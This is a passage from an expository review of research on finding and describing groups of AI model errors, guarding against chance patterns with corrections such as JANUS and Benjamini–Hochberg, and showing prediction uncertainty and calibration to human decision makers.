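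Three people saw each of the 60 slices, which gave 180 hypotheses. To test each hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find the photographs closest to the description, then checked by eye which ones matched. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 hypotheses and left out the other 44. They then compared the model's accuracy on the matching photographs with its accuracy on 100 photographs that CLIP had retrieved for the object alone.

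By this check, 35% of the hypotheses based on random errors were correct, compared with 49% of those based on PLANESPOT and 73% of those based on DOMINO. Only the difference between DOMINO and random errors was statistically significant. The test appears to have treated the hypotheses as independent, although they came from only 15 people and three hypotheses could concern the same slice, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

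The shares also depend on how the researchers looked for matching photographs. CLIP tends to retrieve clear, typical views, which are easy for the model. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the photographs that CLIP retrieved for "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all photographs with broccoli. The researchers therefore repeated the check in two other ways. First, they compared the same matching photographs with all photographs of the object. Second, they made the same comparison but looked for photographs that fitted the description better than they fitted the object's name alone, which turned up harder images.

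| Slices shown | Main check | Compared with all photographs of the object | Compared with all photographs, different search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PLANESPOT | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| DOMINO | 73% | 53% | 89% |

The ranking stayed the same each time, and DOMINO was always significantly better than random errors. But the absolute figures varied too much to say that people are right 73% of the time with DOMINO. It is safer to conclude that DOMINO helped these students, that a substantial share of their conclusions were still wrong, and that the benefit of PLANESPOT is uncertain.

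The participants' own impressions of the two algorithms were similar. They found slices from both easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images with either algorithm, compared with about 9 for random errors.

A slice's coherence, measured by how many of its images matched the description, did not predict whether the hypothesis was correct either. Among hypotheses based on DOMINO or PLANESPOT, the correlation between the two was 0.06. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all hypotheses from the two algorithms. Earlier researchers had often used coherence as evidence that their algorithms worked.

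People also described the same slice differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms (they agreed on "broccoli on pizza", for example), and all three descriptions differed for 30%. Some of this disagreement may come from slices that mix several groups. Participants in a pilot study, who could describe a slice however they liked, often named two groups joined by "or", which fits the merging that Plumb and colleagues had observed.

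### Why a coherent group of errors can mislead

Because the algorithms select for errors, a description can fit every image on the screen and still be wrong. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. It would get 20 out of 200 such photographs wrong. An algorithm that looks for similar errors could return just those 20, and the viewer would conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people, even though it might do better on them than on other zebras.

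The viewer needs to know the error rate among cases with a given property, but the display shows only how common that property is among the errors. If people appear in 80% of all zebra photographs and their presence makes no difference to the model, they will still appear in about 80% of the errors. Taking errors into account during clustering makes the problem worse, because it separates the zebras the model got wrong from similar ones it got right. This would explain Johnson and colleagues' finding that coherence and correctness were unrelated, though they did not test the explanation directly.

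Someone who believes such a description may override the model on a group it handles well, which in the earlier worked example was worse than having no theory. Yet researchers still define the task in terms of high error and coherence. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), for example, defines it as finding the most coherent slices whose error exceeds the average by a set margin.

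The obvious remedy is to look at the whole group, including the cases the model got right. Some of Johnson and colleagues' participants asked for this, and one wanted to retrieve other images to see how good the description was. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that tries to collect every case matching a description, which together form a slice. The paper treats slice discovery as a way to generate hypotheses and the complete slice as the way to check them. When an algorithm has searched through many candidate slices, the model can still perform badly on a complete slice by chance, so *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) calls for separating the search for candidates from their validation.

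### Better names for groups of errors

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to improve the names, choose better cases or reduce the amount of human work. None of the studies below repeated Johnson and colleagues' test of whether people end up with correct hypotheses.

Early automatic names were often unusable. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) quotes one from earlier research, "a photo of setup by banana". Language models write more fluent names, but mistakes in a fluent name can be harder to notice.

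*VISLIX* (2025) describes a tool that clusters an object detector's errors, then uses a language model to explain each error and summarise the explanations for each cluster. One summary attributed a cluster of a dog detector's errors to mistaking towels, pillows or furniture for part of a dog. More likely, the detector had found only part of the dog, or something was blocking the dog from view. Most of the explanations for individual images were sound and mentioned towels and pillows only as surroundings, so the language model probably introduced the mistake when it combined them.

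Six engineers and researchers who work on driver assistance systems tried the tool for half an hour each. They liked it overall, although two found the explanations superficial. One engineer wondered whether snow was a problem for the car detector, searched for cars in snow, and adjusted a slider until the slice contained five false detections and eight missed cars. The engineer concluded that snow cover and poor visibility could cause errors. This is plausible, but the engineer chose the errors by hand, so they are not an independent test of the conclusion. Nobody checked the engineers' conclusions on new images.

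Some indirect evidence suggests that the slices were useful. When the researchers gave a model that detects people extra training on images resembling eight slices the engineers had saved, its score on a standard accuracy measure rose from 75.4% to over 78%. Extra training on the original data instead lowered the score to 72.7%.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) names groups of a model's errors after concepts the model itself uses. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. The software switches each concept on and off to see how much the answer changes, and keeps the concepts that change it most. It then clusters the errors by these concepts and names each cluster after the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

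In one cluster, the model had mistaken land birds for water birds in photographs with water in the background. The concepts suggested that the model also made these errors because it had wrongly judged the birds to be medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds. The background alone doesn't explain the errors, since the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly.

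Konforti and colleagues tested the method only against known biases and did not test it with people. On average, 78% to 100% of the ten images most typical of a slice belonged to the known weak group, compared with 41% to 86% for DOMINO on the same models. The method needs a concept bottleneck model and a good list of concepts, and it cannot name a cause that is missing from the list.

### Starting from descriptions instead of clusters

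Other methods start with the descriptions and then measure the model's performance on every matching case. This largely avoids the zebra problem, because the matching cases include those the model got right.

In HiBug2, a language model that can also process images proposes properties of the main object, the background and the whole image, and tags every image with them. The software then calculates the tested model's accuracy for each combination of tags. The number of combinations grows very quickly, but adding a tag never increases the number of matching images, so once a combination has fewer than ten images, the software can skip every longer combination that contains it. It also drops a combination if the tested model does better on it than on a broader one. Chen and colleagues judged the method by the quality of its properties and slices, the speed of the search and how much the slices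 helped to repair models, not by whether people could then say where a model fails.

Tags don't capture relations between objects well. "Bicycle" and "hidden" do not together mean "a bicycle partly hidden by a person". *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to write whole hypotheses, using both general knowledge of what makes the task hard and captions of the images. A second model scores how well each object fits each hypothesis, from 0 to 1. The software keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more common as the score rises. For instance, it kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected "very distant cars", for which errors showed no consistent trend.

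To test this, three computer vision researchers defined 42 weak slices in a collection of about 12,000 images, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking the cases in each slice. For the 21 object detection slices, 73% of the ten best matches per slice were correct, compared with 63% for HiBug2. The list was also shorter, with 102 hypotheses instead of 3,666 tag combinations. A language model judged that 74% of the hypotheses matched one of the experts' slices, compared with 36% of the combinations.

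Real use would be harder than this test, because the researchers replaced the detectors' predictions with the right answers everywhere outside the defined slices, which removed all other errors. People defined the right answers, but nobody tested whether the hypotheses improved anyone's understanding. Zhang and colleagues also show an interactive version in which users choose the hypotheses to check, but they report no user study of it.

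For image generators, software can create new cases instead of searching old ones. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 758 things with 437 properties to write prompts, starting with the thing alone ("a dog") and then adding one or two properties ("a jumping dog"). The generator produced 25 images for each prompt, and a model that can interpret images answered multiple-choice questions about what they showed. A prompt failed if fewer than 80% of the answers matched it. The search then skipped all longer versions of that prompt, so a failure on "a dog" counts as a failure for every kind of dog, and the final list contains the simplest prompts that fail.

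The search tried 439,467 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, and recorded 247,430 failures. SDXL Turbo, a newer model, failed on fewer of the simple prompts (12% of those asking for a single thing, against 21%), so the search went on to try many more complex ones and recorded 439,942 failures. The higher total therefore doesn't mean that SDXL Turbo is worse. In one failure, it drew a paper airplane when asked for a paper helicopter.

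People took part in this study only to check the automatic grader. They agreed with it on 96% of the things but on only about 85% of the properties, so some of the recorded failures are probably the grader's mistakes. The list is too long for anyone to read, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether a selection or summary of it would help people predict which prompts will fail.

### Asking a person along the way

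A person can also guide the search while it runs. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) starts with a single error. The language model GPT-5 wrongly said that Montreal is further north than London, perhaps because it associates cold places with the north. The software could then suggest a similar case, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south. GPT-5 wrongly answered south. A person confirms that the two errors belong together, and the software uses each of the person's answers to choose the next case and to learn what the group has in common.

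In the experiments, the most effective way to keep the number of questions low was to ask about the cases where the software was least sure. The experiments used online comments already labelled by group, such as comments about women, comments about Christians, and comments that readers disagreed with. For the "disagree" group, the best version classified comments correctly 85.8% of the time after seeing 250 of the 12,504 labels. A simpler version that used features from a sparse autoencoder reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels. Groups with typical vocabulary, such as comments about Christians, were easier to learn than groups defined by readers' reactions.

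The method is designed to use a human helper, but in the experiments, software looked up the stored labels instead. A real helper would have to decide whether two errors are of the same kind, and Johnson and colleagues' participants often disagreed about that.

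## Checking that a reported pattern is not a product of chance

A search for correlations or weak slices examines many candidates and shows a person the few that look strongest. Some of these look strong only by luck. Suppose an auditor checks 41 properties of a model's test questions, such as length or topic, none of which is related to the model's errors. At the usual 5% level, an unrelated property passes a statistical test 5% of the time, so about two of the 41 will pass on average (41 × 0.05 = 2.05). If the properties are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴¹, or about 88%. Jiang and colleagues' software can compare 1.9 billion pairs of features, and 5% of those is 95 million pairs.

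In an online survey described in *Towards Sustainable Insights* (Binnig, De Stefani and colleagues), people who go to saunas were more likely to know that Mike Stonebraker, a database researcher, is not a character in "The Simpsons". Nobody would take this correlation seriously, but a chance finding that a chatbot fails on long questions would be easy to believe.

Luck also exaggerates patterns that are partly real. The gap an auditor measures is the true gap plus or minus some luck, so the largest measured gap is likely to be one that luck has increased. If a model gets half of 55 questions wrong and each property applies to half of the questions, the largest gap among 41 unrelated properties will usually be around 30 percentage points.

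*Measurement Under Selection* tested 34 properties of questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark about long documents. On the first half of the questions, the model's error rate was 36 points lower when names were frequent, but on the other half it was only 5 points lower.

### Decoys and held-out cases

The paper introduces JANUS, a procedure for deciding which error patterns to report. It has five steps:

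1. The auditor fixes a list of yes/no properties without looking at the errors to be analysed, and splits the cases into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. For each property, the software calculates the "lift" in the discovery set, which is the error rate of cases with the property minus the error rate of cases without it.
3. The software creates decoys by picking properties at random and shuffling their yes/no labels among the cases. If 20 of 80 questions are long, the decoy labels 20 random questions as "long". Any lift it shows is luck.
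4. The software compares the real properties with the decoys and sets a minimum lift, τ.
5. It recalculates the lift of each remaining property in the holdout set. It reports the property only if the lift has the same direction as before and is at least 10 points.

To choose τ, the software estimates what proportion of the selected patterns are false:

estimated false discovery proportion = (L / K) × D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

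Here L is the number of real properties and K is the number of decoys. R(τ) and D(τ) are the numbers of real properties and decoys whose lift is at least τ in either direction. Suppose there are 10 real properties and 200 decoys, and 10 of the decoys have a lift of at least 25 points. That is 5% of the decoys, so we would expect about 0.5 of the 10 real properties to reach 25 points by chance. If six real properties reach it, the estimate is 0.5 / 6, or about 8%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold for which the estimate is at most 10%.

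The researchers first tried this on a task with a deliberate difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, had to find a renewal code in a document full of tables. In half of the 160 questions, one table linked each project directly to its code. In the other half, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. It got 65% of the three-step questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the direct ones. In several cases it stopped early and returned the vendor or the subsidiary.

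JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five involved the long chain, alone or combined with something else, so they probably describe a single weakness. The sixth was a strength. The model made fewer errors when the rows it needed were near the ends of the tables (22.5% compared with 50%).

JANUS confirmed no patterns on two public benchmarks where the true patterns are unknown: MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs (150 questions and seven properties), and LongBench v2 (115 questions and 41 properties). SliceLine, a program that searches for groups with high error rates, found groups in both. In one LongBench group, defined by three properties, the model got 93% of the questions wrong, compared with 51% overall. An auditor who didn't check this group on new questions could easily have reported it as a weakness.

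### Permutation tests and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction

Statisticians already had tools for this problem, including the permutation test. It reassigns a property's yes/no labels to the cases in every possible way that keeps the group sizes the same. The p-value is the share of these assignments that give a gap at least as large as the real one. For yes/no properties, software can calculate it exactly, without generating random decoys.

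The Benjamini–Hochberg correction then accounts for the number of tests. It sorts the p-values of all L properties from smallest to largest and finds the last position r at which

p ≤ q × r / L

It accepts the property at that position and all those before it. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the false discovery rate, the share of accepted patterns that are false on average, at or below q. With 41 properties and q = 10%, the smallest p-value passes by itself only if it is at most about 0.0024. The property that shrank from 36 points to 5 had a p-value of 0.00825, which looks convincing on its own. Correcting for 34 properties multiplies that p-value by 34, giving 0.28, so the property fails.

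At q = 10%, Benjamini–Hochberg selected the same six properties as JANUS in the table task and none on the public benchmarks. To compare how often the two methods report false patterns, the researchers shuffled the errors among the cases 50,000 times, so that any pattern found would be false. The table shows how often each method selected at least one property.

| Data | Benjamini–Hochberg, discovery only | With holdout check | JANUS, discovery only | With holdout check |
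|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table task | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

JANUS did worse partly because it used only 100 decoys. With so few, there may by chance be none above a high threshold, and the estimated share of false patterns is then zero. In a separate simulation on LongBench v2, using 1,000 decoys lowered the rate of false reports after the holdout check from 8.4% to 3.7%. An auditor who can calculate p-values seems to have little reason to use decoys instead. The holdout check is worth keeping with either method, since it removed well over half of the false reports.

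### Real patterns that the check misses

The researchers also simulated audits in which one property raised the error rate from a base of 40%. With the sample sizes above, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. For JANUS to confirm a difference 80% of the time, it had to be about 36 points in audits the size of the table task or MuSiQue, and about 46 points in one the size of LongBench v2. In their study of people looking at slices, Johnson and colleagues counted a gap of just over 20 points as a real weakness. The empty results on the public benchmarks therefore don't rule out weaknesses of that size.

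More data would help. For the holdout check alone, the paper gives an approximate number of cases needed:

n ≈ z² / (δ − c)² × [ (p₀ + δ)(1 − p₀ − δ) / π + p₀(1 − p₀) / (1 − π) ]

In this formula, δ is the true difference, c is the minimum difference for reporting, p₀ is the error rate without the property, and π is the share of cases that have the property. For an 80% chance of passing, z is 0.84. If the base error rate is 40% and the minimum is 10 points, a true difference of 20 points needs about 68 holdout cases for that chance when half of them have the property, but about 189 when only a tenth do. The discovery set needs its own cases in addition to these.

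For a given amount of data, a stricter threshold lets through fewer false patterns but excludes more real ones. The right balance depends on what people will do with the list of reported patterns. In the earlier worked example, overriding the AI helped on average once about a third of the overridden cases came from the tenth of cases where it was weak. People could therefore act on a list of such patterns without doing harm on average, even if up to about two-thirds were false. A hospital that would withdraw a system because of one reported weakness would need a much stricter threshold.

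### False findings from exploring charts

JANUS needs a list of properties in advance, but people often explore results by filtering charts until something stands out. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) describes this as a series of implicit tests. For example, a researcher called Eve selects the people in a census chart who earn more than $50,000 and watches how the chart of men and women changes. She is testing whether income and gender are related, even if she never runs a statistical test. If nothing interesting appears, she tries another filter and forgets the first.

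Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people draw false conclusions when they explore data visually. They generated artificial data about sleep and shopping, so they knew which relationships were real. They asked 28 people to explore the data and report any reliable observations, for example that people over 55 sleep less than younger people. Over 60% of the reported findings were false.

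The researchers also used questions and eye tracking to count the comparisons people made but did not report (Hullman and Gelman, 2021, *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*). On average, each person reported about 5.5 findings and made about 22 other comparisons, according to *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics* (Garg and Wang, 2022), a set of university slides about the study. Experience with statistics or charts did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

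Formal tests removed most of the false findings. When the researchers tested the reported findings on the same data, 11% of those that passed were false. This fell to 4.6% when they used new data, and to 6% when they used the same data but corrected for every comparison, including unreported ones. Software that records what a person has looked at could therefore make testing on the same data almost as reliable as testing on new data, although in this study people had to reconstruct the comparisons from recordings.

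In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) question whether 60% is as bad as it sounds. Nobody had told the participants how serious a false finding would be, so they may have tried to report as many findings as possible. The charts also didn't show how uncertain the averages were.

### Changing what the display shows

Sarma and colleagues tested both explanations with 180 people, who saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at a time. Each chart showed the profits of 20 of a region's 200 stores, and people had to mark the regions where the average store was profitable. They won 50 points for each region they marked correctly and lost 150 for each they marked wrongly. The researchers chose these values to encourage people to keep false discoveries below 25%.

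One group saw a dot for each store. A second group saw the average with an interval around it, and a third saw a curve showing how likely different values of the true average were. Of the regions people marked, 39% were not profitable in the interval group and 34% in the curve group. A program that tested each region without correction would have been wrong on about 45% of the regions it marked. The group that saw only dots did worse than that, and many of them counted the dots above and below zero. Testing with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction did best, with 5% to 17% of the marked regions wrong.

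Showing uncertainty therefore helped people, but few of them corrected for the number of charts. Only two of the 180 described doing so in advance, and people were about as likely to mark an unprofitable region with 20 charts as with 12. However, people who saw intervals or curves also missed more of the profitable regions. Everyone played for points, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the points contributed.

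Plotting individual records as dots still seems better than showing only averages. Hullman and Gelman describe experiments by Nguyen and others in which novices drew conclusions from charts of website visits and similar data. Those who saw individual records were less confident than those who saw only averages, and adjusted more to whether the chart contained 50 records or 1,000.

The lineup protocol uses decoys to test patterns in charts. A person tries to pick out the real chart from decoys that software has generated from data with no relationship. With 19 decoys, someone guessing will pick the real chart only 5% of the time. Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, point out that realistic decoys are hard to make, and that unrealistic ones make the real chart obvious for reasons unrelated to the pattern.

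One study tested a simpler precaution: asking people what they expect before showing them the data. Half of the 80 participants first drew the relationship they expected between, for example, a programmer's income and free time. Then everyone saw a scatterplot, usually with only nine points, and described what they thought the true relationship was. People who had drawn their expectation were right 54% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the others. Of the relationships they reported, 47.2% were false, compared with 53.5% for the others. In a second experiment, highlighting evidence against people's expectations and showing the uncertainty of the sample did not significantly improve the results further.

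This result may not carry over to hidden correlations. The researchers had set the true relationships to match what a crowd of other people believed, so participants' expectations were usually a good guide. The same was true in *Trust Your Gut* (Koonchanok, Papka and Reda, 2024), which found that people often judged relationships better than an ideal statistical model when the sample was extreme, although they were overconfident. Nobody expected Tulu-3 to write "I hope it is correct" after certain problems, so someone relying on their expectations might have dismissed that pattern as noise.

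A tool that suggests charts could instead check them before showing them. Standard corrections don't work here, because they assume that the list of tests was fixed before anyone saw the data, while each new suggestion depends on earlier results. *VizRec* (2018) describes two solutions. The safer one is to test every suggestion on data that the search did not use, which leaves less data for the search. The other is to correct for every chart the tool could have suggested. If there are 1,000 of them, each must pass at a significance level of 0.00005 (0.05 / 1,000), so the tool will miss many real patterns. The number of candidates is also growing, because AI agents can now produce hundreds of complete analyses of one dataset (*ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026).

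Withholding an unconfirmed pattern is probably a stronger safeguard than showing it with a warning. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (2026) argues that warnings and similar measures work only if viewers are already sceptical and trust the warning, and that corrections have limited effect once a misleading chart has spread.

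## Showing how uncertain a single prediction is

A confirmed weak slice gives a doctor reason to be careful with a whole group of patients. Many systems can also estimate how likely each patient's prediction is to be right, for example "yes, 70%". If these estimates are accurate, they will be lower for patients on whom the system tends to fail. The doctor can then see roughly where the error boundary lies without knowing what those patients have in common.

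### Where the number comes from

Most systems that choose between categories calculate a probability for each one and return the most probable. The hospital system might calculate 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", so a designer can display "70%" without further calculation. But answers labelled "70%" may not be right 70% of the time. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the high-confidence predictions of modern neural networks are often wrong, and their low-confidence predictions can be right.

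Another method is to alter the case slightly and see whether the prediction changes. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) made 100 copies of each case, added a little random noise to each copy, and ran the model on all of them. If the hospital system's probabilities for a patient stay between 0.65 and 0.75, small errors in the record hardly change the prediction. If they range from 0.4 to 0.9, a small error could reverse it.

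Developers can also train several models for the same task and measure how much they disagree. Marusich and colleagues tried this with three kinds of model but got better uncertainty estimates from one of them alone. Researchers still debate how reliable the method is. One reason for doubt is that models trained on the same records can all give the same wrong answer.

### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To check this, researchers group its past answers by confidence and calculate the accuracy of each group. The table shows two imaginary systems that each gave 1,000 answers.

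| Stated confidence | Number of answers | System A: share correct | System B: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 60% | 55% |
| 80% | 300 | 80% | 65% |
| 95% | 500 | 95% | 80% |

System A is perfectly calibrated, while system B is overconfident. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. For system B it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.5 × 15 = 13 percentage points. The developer could reduce the error by displaying "80%" wherever system B now gives 95%, if future cases resemble past ones.

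Good calibration doesn't guarantee that the number is useful. If the AI in the earlier worked example displayed its overall accuracy, 90%, for every case, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell from the display which cases were in its weak tenth. Displaying 50% for those cases and 94.4% for the rest would be just as well calibrated and far more useful.

The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Displaying "90%" for every answer scores 0.09, while displaying the two separate figures scores about 0.072.

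### Randomness and missing knowledge

*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) explains the two main kinds of uncertainty with an example. Someone who wants to buy a luxury city flat asks their aunt, an estate agent who sells houses in the countryside, what it is worth. She gives a wide range of prices. Part of her uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the outcome. Similar flats sell for different prices depending on who happens to be looking. The rest is epistemic, because she has little experience with luxury city flats.

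The two kinds of uncertainty are reduced in different ways. Seeing more sales of city flats would reduce the aunt's epistemic uncertainty but not the randomness of the market. Learning a new fact about each flat, such as its view, can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, because some of the apparent randomness came from a missing variable. However, a model with more variables usually needs more examples, so adding variables tends to increase epistemic uncertainty.

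With several models that each predict a price and a spread around it, a standard formula separates the two:

total variance = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' predictions

The average variance estimates the aleatoric part, and the disagreement between the models estimates the epistemic part. Suppose three models predict $280,000, $300,000 and $320,000, each with a standard deviation of $30,000. In squared thousands of dollars, the aleatoric part is 900 and the epistemic part is about 267. The total is about 1,167, a standard deviation of about $34,000. More training examples could bring the three predictions closer together, but the standard deviation of $30,000 would remain.

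### What each display asks of the reader

| Display | Example | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "85% confident" | Know what the percentage is a percentage of |
| Ordered words | "High confidence" | Guess how often "high" turns out to be right |
| Interval | $270,000 to $330,000 | Know how often the true value falls inside |
| Colour scale | Duller colours for less certain predictions | Judge a shade and turn it into a degree of doubt |
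| Quantile dotplot | 20 dots along a scale | Count dots |

People disagree about what a confidence percentage means, even though it looks precise. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who regularly use AI chatbots. Some took the percentage to be the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

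Expressing confidence in words avoids false precision, but words are just as open to interpretation as numbers. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues used words instead of numbers in their experiment, partly because earlier researchers had treated 75% as high confidence in one study and as medium in another.

An interval suits a quantity, such as a price. For a category, such as a diagnosis, a prediction set lists the possible answers instead. Readers can easily confuse confidence intervals with prediction intervals. A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know an average, while a 95% prediction interval shows where a single new outcome is likely to fall and is usually much wider. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) cites an experiment in which confidence intervals could mislead people more than prediction intervals.

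A quantile dotplot lets people estimate probabilities by counting dots. The version in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) has 20 dots, each representing a 5% chance of the outcome below it. Suppose such a plot shows when a bus will arrive, and two dots lie before minute 8. Someone who reaches the stop at minute 8 has a 10% chance of having missed the bus.

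*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing uncertainty helps people decide when to leave for the bus. Each participant made 40 decisions and had a financial incentive to choose well. If they missed the bus, the next one came about half an hour later. People who saw dotplots performed more consistently than people who saw only a predicted time. The standard deviation of their results was 3 percentage points, which was 4 points lower. Curves showing the chance that the bus had arrived by each minute worked nearly as well. Text such as "90% chance of arriving after minute 8" did worse, and its effect depended on which probability it gave.

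*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) points out that every distribution of arrival times in this experiment had a different predicted time. An ideal reader who knew all the distributions could therefore have identified the right one from the predicted time alone, and the dotplots would have added no information. The dotplots helped real people because they made the information easier to use.

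Dotplots need an explanation. In a pilot study for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people who had never seen a dotplot found it fuzzier than a smooth curve of the same data. In a second pilot, which included an explanation, people found the dotplot more concrete than the curve.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with a note that it was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their own answer. The AI got 10 of the 20 puzzles (50%) right, while people working alone in a pilot study got about 26% right.

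The researchers counted the AI's confidence as calibrated on eight puzzles, where it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. They counted it as miscalibrated on seven, where it was high for a wrong answer or low for a right one. On the remaining five, the AI was moderately confident. After people saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when its confidence was calibrated, but by only 2 when it was miscalibrated.

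People mostly followed the confidence label. When the AI was right but only slightly confident, people who had started with a wrong answer kept it far more often than they switched to the right one. When the AI was right and highly confident, such people switched more often than they kept their answer. When the AI was wrong, high confidence made people more likely to abandon their own right answer.

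The labels were nearly useless over the whole session, since they pointed the right way on eight puzzles and the wrong way on seven. Participants didn't know this. The researchers had also arranged the first three puzzles so that the AI made no mistakes and showed no miscalibrated confidence. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference between 20 and 2 points may come from the puzzles. Since every answer came with a confidence label, the experiment can't show whether calibrated labels are better than none.

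However, Fregosi and colleagues cite a finding by Vodrahalli and others that making an AI appear more confident than it should can sometimes improve people's decisions, because people don't take probabilities at face value. If people treat 80% as 65%, displaying a higher number could correct for that. But it would mislead anyone who reads the number literally, and the designer would have to know how each user misreads it.

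### Comparing uncertainty with a bare prediction

Marusich and colleagues tested whether showing people the uncertainty of an AI's prediction helps them. In their first experiment, 445 people read descriptions of real individuals and made a judgment about each one, such as whether a student would pass or fail a course. One group had no AI, another saw the AI's prediction, and a third also saw how certain the prediction was. Everyone did eight practice cases and 40 test cases, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

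Showing people the prediction alone improved their accuracy a great deal. Adding the uncertainty led to a smaller further improvement, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The confidence of people who saw the uncertainty also tracked their accuracy more closely.

People chose between two answers and had the same information as the AI. If the AI is well calibrated, its prediction is more likely to be right than wrong even when its confidence is low, so an ideal user with no knowledge of their own would always accept it. Showing the uncertainty therefore probably helped by discouraging people from overriding the AI when it was confident. Even so, only 7 of 148 people who saw the uncertainty scored higher than the AI, compared with 2 of 150 who saw only the prediction.

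The uncertainty estimates were also better than many would be in practice. The researchers knew the right answers and used them to choose an estimation method and check how good it was before showing participants anything. A hospital can do this with past patients, but not with the patient a doctor is currently seeing.

In a second experiment with 600 people, Marusich and colleagues compared a needle on a dial with a dotplot, and a single probability with a whole distribution. Neither comparison showed a significant difference in accuracy. This is consistent with the success of dotplots in the bus experiment, because the two tasks need different information. Someone deciding when to leave needs to know the chance of missing the bus at each minute, while a single probability is enough to choose between "pass" and "fail".

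### When accurate confidence doesn't help

Accurate confidence can change people's behaviour without improving their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and others in which people were more likely to accept high-confidence predictions than low-confidence ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because the cases on which the AI had low confidence were also hard for people. In the earlier example, a perfect warning would have gained people nothing if they had been right on 50% of the weak tenth, as the AI was, instead of 80%.

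According to the same paper, Rechkemmer and Yin found that stated confidence influenced whether people believed a prediction was right, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, people received feedback 48 times, so they could learn how useful the display was, a chance that doctors predicting events years ahead rarely have.

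Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance*, found that two ways of showing a model's uncertainty led people to accept more of its predictions when that uncertainty was low, but neither significantly reduced the average error. People predicted how graduate school applicants would rank, with help from a simple statistical model. Some of the model's predictions came with a violin plot (a shape that is wider where a value is more likely) and others with a row of question marks, where more golden ones meant more uncertainty. In the main group of 50 people, when the model's uncertainty was low, they accepted 59% of predictions shown alone, 65% with a violin plot and 74% with question marks. When its uncertainty was high, the displays had no significant effect. A second group of 27 people gave the same overall result.

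Chatbots can also express doubt in the answer itself, and Warren and colleagues point out that people's reactions depend heavily on how that doubt is phrased. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reports that hedging led people to accept fewer answers but did not improve their accuracy. But Holstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which showing a language model's uncertainty reduced reliance and improved performance.

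### Whether people treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently

In Holstein and colleagues' first experiment, 80 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a price range from a simulated AI, and could revise their estimates. Half learned that the width of the range came from "data uncertainty" (aleatoric) and half that it came from "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). Everyone had to pass a test on the meaning of the term before taking part.

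The researchers measured reliance with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

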